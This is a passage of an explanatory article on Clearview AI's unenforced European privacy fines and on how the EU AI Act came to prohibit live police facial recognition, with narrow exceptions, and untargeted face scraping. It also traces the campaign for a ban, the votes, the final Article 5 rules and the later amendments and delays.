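Clearview has neither appealed nor paid its fines in the EU. In April 2025, a joint investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia found that the company had not paid "a single euro" and appeared not to have deleted Europeans' data (Solomon, *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators*, 2025).

The Greek authorities could not deliver their decision to Clearview. The regulator sent it through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address. In September 2024 the consulate recorded that nobody from the company had come to collect it. Italy also tried its consulate and got no reply, and its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. In France, Clearview did not respond to the 2021 order or attend the hearing about its fine.

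Delivery would have solved only part of the problem. A regulator can collect a fine from Google or Meta because those companies have offices and assets in the EU. Clearview appears to have none there, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect a GDPR fine. A study for the EDPB had warned of this in 2021, before any of the fines. Many countries treat a foreign regulator's penalty as a matter of public law and refuse to enforce it unless a treaty requires them to.

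Biometric Update reported that the legal scholar Catherine Jasserand had found further obstacles. The United States has no federal law on recognising foreign judgments, so individual states decide. They would require a decision to be final, and could still reject it as contrary to public policy or because Clearview had no presence in the country that issued it. At the time, the European decisions were provisional or open to appeal. Finality may now be less of an obstacle, because the Austrian privacy group noyb says that Clearview never challenged the EU decisions.

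Greek officials told Solomon that they had considered a reprimand but chose a €20 million fine to show how seriously they took the case, although they did not expect to collect it. One official called the strategy "name and shame". The GDPR was supposed to prevent such enforcement problems by requiring foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact. Clearview never appointed one, and the Austrian order to do so depends on the company's cooperation.

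Regulators have therefore looked for others to hold responsible. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, and began examining whether the company's directors were personally liable. France's regulator reportedly approached the US Federal Trade Commission.

On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, as Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported. The GDPR lets member states add their own criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some violations. Prosecutors have powers that data protection authorities lack, including EU-wide procedures against individuals, so a successful case could make it risky for Clearview's executives to travel to Europe. A complaint only asks prosecutors to act and does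 not mean they have charged anyone.

### Clearview's business since 2022

Heikkilä's headline describes Clearview's position in the EU fairly well. The company says it has no customers there, and Solomon found that its service appeared to be accessible from the EU only through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. But the fines can't have driven Clearview out, because it had already declared itself unavailable to EU customers in May 2021. The EDPB's letter and the Swedish decision against the police both came before that statement. Those decisions had a practical advantage over the later fines, because a regulator can enforce its rulings against its own country's police.

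Use of Clearview grew outside the EU. Eighteen Ukrainian government agencies were using it by November 2023 and had identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers with it, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*. Police searches doubled in a year to 2 million by June 2024. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection signed an agreement for access to the database, adding to Clearview's $9.2 million contract with the immigration enforcement agency ICE, ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* reported. The database includes photographs of Europeans, so a person in Athens or Milan can turn up in an American investigation even though police in Greece and Italy cannot lawfully run the same search.

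## The campaign to ban remote biometric identification in the AI Act

The regulators who fined Clearview relied on data protection laws that the EU adopted before the company existed. In the AI Act, lawmakers could decide in advance which uses of facial recognition to ban. Most of the argument was about one clause, on live identification by the police in public places.

### The Commission's proposal

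Article 5 of the Commission's April 2021 proposal listed the uses of AI to be prohibited. Point 1(d) barred the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, subject to exemptions that IAPP's *A look at what's in the EU's newly proposed regulation on AI* called "broad".

The proposal let police use remote biometric identification for three purposes. They could search for specific potential victims of crime, such as missing children, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes proposal for regulating AI*. They could also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for people suspected of serious crimes. A suspect's alleged offence had to fall within the 32 categories in the European arrest warrant rules and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority had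 to approve each use beforehand.

Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, distinguished remote biometric identification from one-to-one checks at borders. The Portugal News (2021) quoted her as saying that remote identification tracks many people at once and that "any such use is highly risky from a fundamental rights point of view". Yet the proposal prohibited only live use by the police. It classed retrospective searches and live identification by companies or other public bodies as high-risk, which made them subject to requirements such as documentation and human oversight but did not ban them.

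### The case for a full ban

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of rights groups that included EDRi, had started campaigning before the proposal appeared. It used a European Citizens' Initiative, a procedure by which a million signatures oblige the Commission to consider proposing a law. The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. The organisers had a year to collect the signatures in at least seven countries, according to EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021), published at the launch that February. By May 2022 they had just over 70,000.

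The coalition had more success in Parliament. After the draft leaked, which Heikkilä reported in April 2021, 62 MEPs asked the Commission to ban all biometric mass surveillance, according to EDRi's *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021). EDRi objected that the official proposal let companies and other public authorities use live identification, and that restricting only "real-time" use could still allow services such as Clearview's.

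In May 2022, 53 organisations proposed precise amendments in an open letter to MEPs, which appears in Statewatch's *EU* (2022). They wanted the ban to cover both public and private bodies and both live and retrospective identification, and asked Parliament to delete every exception. Unlocking a phone or using a passport gate would remain legal. They counted a camera as "remote" if it stood far enough away to be able to scan several people, even if a sign warned people about it.

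The signatories argued that such systems end anonymity in public, discourage people from protesting and treat everyone as a suspect. They also feared that the exceptions would legalise existing practices.

In June 2021, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, took a similar position in a joint opinion. In their press release, *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), they called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features, including faces, gait, voice and keystrokes, in public spaces "in any context". The heads of the two bodies wrote that remote identification in public spaces "means the end of anonymity in those places".

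The data protection watchdogs' opinion did not bind the legislators, but it carried weight because they supervise the existing rules. They also objected to the exceptions on legal grounds. Bird & Bird's *Data protection watchdogs call for a ban on automated facial recognition* reports that they considered the Commission's approach disproportionate. To find a few people in a station, the police would have to process the faces of everyone passing through.

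The campaign's best argument is that a search for one missing child needs the same cameras and software as a search for a protester, and scans the same crowd. This holds even if the police behave impeccably. The examples of abuse in the open letter are less persuasive. Several come from China, Russia and Hong Kong, where no independent court restrains the government's use of the technology, so they do not show how a Dutch or Finnish force would act under a judge's order.

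### The case for police exceptions

Many governments and centre-right MEPs wanted the police to keep some access to the technology. In her December 2023 explainer, Heikkilä singled out France as a fierce opponent of Parliament's ban and wrote that countries opposed to it wanted to use the technology to fight crime and terrorism. In Parliament, the opposition came mainly from the European People's Party (EPP), the largest centre-right group.

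They argue that a total ban would permit harm that live recognition might prevent. If someone abducts a child and the police have a photograph and a likely route, live recognition at a few stations might find the child within hours. A total ban would forbid this even if a judge, the child's parents and nearly everyone in the station agreed to it. The Act reflects this reasoning by requiring anyone deciding whether to allow a live search to consider the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm "if the system were not used".

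Supporters of exceptions also dispute the term "mass surveillance". The software scans everyone, but if it searches for only a handful of faces and the police discard every template that does not match, the state learns nothing about the rest of the crowd. On this view, the intrusion depends on the watchlist, how long the search lasts and what the police keep, all of which a law can limit. Courts already approve phone taps and house searches, which reveal far more about each person they affect.

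Another argument against a total ban is that each country should decide for itself, because policing is largely a national responsibility and countries face different threats. An EU law that sets only outer limits would leave them that choice, so a cautious parliament could keep live recognition illegal while another permits it.

The case for retrospective searches is even stronger, because police in many member states already relied on them. The amendments in the open letter would have stopped an investigator from comparing a frame from a street camera at a murder scene with a database of mugshots.

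Much of the disagreement was about whether narrow exceptions would stay narrow. Campaigners expected governments to install cameras for emergencies and then lengthen the list of permitted uses, while governments expected courts and parliaments to prevent that. In 2021 there was little European evidence for either prediction, since most live systems were trials. The lack of evidence also weakened the governments' claims about benefits.

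### From the resolution to the final vote

On 6 October 2021 Parliament adopted its non-binding resolution on AI in criminal law by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. POLITICO reported the resolution as a call for a ban. The text asked for a ban on police processing of biometric data "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". A supporter of exceptions could argue that a brief search for one kidnapper does not lead to mass surveillance and so fell outside the ban.

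The following month, Germany's Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats agreed a coalition deal that called for EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. The deal mattered because votes in the Council depend partly on population, and Germany has the largest in the EU. The 2022 open letter cited the deal, along with Italy's moratorium on public facial recognition and Portugal's decision to drop a law that would have allowed some forms of it. But the Social Democrats, who led the German coalition, later backed the 2026 law that gave the federal police live recognition.

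According to an IAPP digest, POLITICO also reported in 2021 that Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, supported a total ban. Renew's support gave the Socialists, the Greens and the Left the majority they needed to write a ban into Parliament's negotiating position, even if the EPP opposed it.

The Council's position of December 2022 kept both the ban on live police use and its exceptions. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its own version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. This text banned anyone from using live identification in public spaces and allowed retrospective identification only with a court's approval, to prosecute serious crimes. It also added a ban on untargeted scraping of facial images.

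The 499 MEPs who voted for the whole law did not all support its ban on live recognition. The EPP had proposed amendments to restore exceptions for missing people, terrorist threats and serious crime. Parliament rejected them, and many EPP members then voted for the law. The vote on the 2021 resolution is a better measure of how divided MEPs were over policing.

Heikkilä (2023) reported in *Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act* that the final negotiations lasted nearly 40 hours. The negotiators missed their Wednesday deadline and reached a deal late on Friday 8 December. Without a deal, the law might have been delayed until after the European elections of June 2024, according to TNW's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023). The article's subheading describes the outcome for the police as a "narrow exception".

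Parliament gave up its total ban on live police use but kept the ban on scraping. It approved the final law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as Morrison Foerster's *EU AI Act* (2024) recorded.

| Text | Live use by police | Live use by others | Retrospective use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Ban with three exceptions | High-risk, no ban | High-risk, no ban |
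| Open letter, May 2022 | Full ban | Full ban | Full ban |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Full ban | Full ban | Ban except for serious crime, with court approval |
| Final Act, 2024 | Ban with three exceptions | High-risk, no ban | High-risk, with extra conditions for police |

The final Act looks much like the Commission's proposal, but the exceptions are tighter. The number of offence categories fell from 32 to 16, and the offences must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three.

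### What Article 5 prohibits

The clause on live identification, now point 1(h) of the adopted text (available at artificialintelligenceact.eu), prohibits the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. A shopping centre or stadium counts as publicly accessible even if it is privately owned or charges for entry. The ban also covers a company that runs the system on behalf of the police, but not a shop that scans customers for its own purposes, though the shop must still comply with the GDPR.

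The police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the 16 listed offences, which include terrorism, murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

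Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must first assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. A court or an independent administrative authority must then authorise each use and check that its duration, location and list of targets go no further than strictly necessary. In an emergency the police can start at once, but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output.

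Police may use live identification only if their member state has passed a law that sets out the procedure and specifies which of the Act's three purposes it allows. That law may be stricter than the Act. Germany's 2026 law, for example, leaves out the broadest purpose, the search for suspects in past crimes.

Because of this requirement, the Act does not itself authorise any search, so the campaigners' warning that it would legalise what it claimed to ban is too strong as a description of the law. The warning has held up better as a political forecast, since a government can now say that EU law expressly permits live recognition. Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's head of policy, gave a version of the warning in *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), where she wrote that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live public facial recognition and that the Act was a step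 towards legalising it. EDRi also saw an opportunity in the requirement, because campaigners could fight the exceptions again in each national parliament.

The Act has wider gaps. It does not apply to national security, and AlgorithmWatch's *AI act* points out that a government invoking this exemption could use even prohibited systems without the Act's safeguards. Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, called the ban only an "in-principle prohibition" in an analysis that Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* summarised, and argued that police could exploit lighter rules for systems being tested. Korff had signed the 2022 open letter, so he was a party to the debate, but the Act's text supports his description of the ban.

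### Retrospective searches and scraping

Article 26(10) sets the rules for retrospective identification, among the duties of those who use high-risk systems. When the police search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority can grant it, and the Act requires that authority to be independent only for live searches. The crime need not be serious, although Parliament had asked in 2023 to limit retrospective searches to serious crimes.

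Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption appears to cover the most common type of search, running an unknown person's face from security footage of a crime through a police database. Searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person are illegal, which should rule out identifying everyone at a peaceful demonstration. But if someone there breaks a window, police have a link to an offence, and the dispute is then over how many faces they need to search.

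Point 1(e) of Article 5 bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras, a description that closely fits Clearview's method. The ban covers selling such a system as well as using it, and has no exception for the police.

It is less certain whether the new ban applies to Clearview. The Act covers a foreign company that puts its system on the EU market or whose system produces results for use in the EU, and Clearview says it has no customers there. The GDPR's rule on monitoring gave regulators a broader basis for their fines. The ban may do more to deter European companies from copying Clearview than to remove Europeans from its database.

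### Heikkilä's account of the result

Heikkilä wrote in December 2023 that European police would need court approval to use biometric identification in public, and could use it only for 16 specific crimes. The final law does list 16 offences, but it also accepts approval from an independent administrative authority and lets police start without approval in an emergency. The list applies only to searches for suspects, so police can also use the technology to look for a missing person even when nobody suspects a crime.

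She returned to the law in *The AI Act is done. Here's what will (and won't) change* (2024), a newsletter that the Benton Institute lists under 19 March 2024. She wrote that the Act banned real-time facial recognition in public places and the building of face databases by scraping, but with "pretty huge caveats", since police could still use the technology against serious crimes such as terrorism and kidnapping. Her summary of the rules on live identification is fair, but it omits that the exceptions have no effect in a country until its parliament adopts them, and that police may use retrospective searches for lesser crimes too.

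Her forecast that the bans would start later in 2024 was slightly early. In May of that year, EDRi also expected them to start before the end of 2024, since they would apply six months and 20 days after official publication. For that to happen, the EU had to publish the law by early June. It published the text on 12 July, so the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and the bans applied from 2 February 2025.

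### Guidelines and amendments

Two days after the bans took effect, the Commission approved the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which interpret "untargeted" scraping as collecting faces indiscriminately rather than searching for images of particular people. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but regulators use them. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, for example, bases its advice to companies on them in *Prohibited practices*.

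National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025. A year after the bans took effect, none had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026). This may mean organisations are complying, but responsibility for enforcement is also divided among many authorities.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, shows that the clauses on live identification and scraping did not change.

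The conditions on retrospective identification in Article 26(10) were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with most other rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Police forces with search systems already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design of those systems. Until then, the police directive and national law remain the main limits on retrospective identification, the kind of facial recognition that European police use most.
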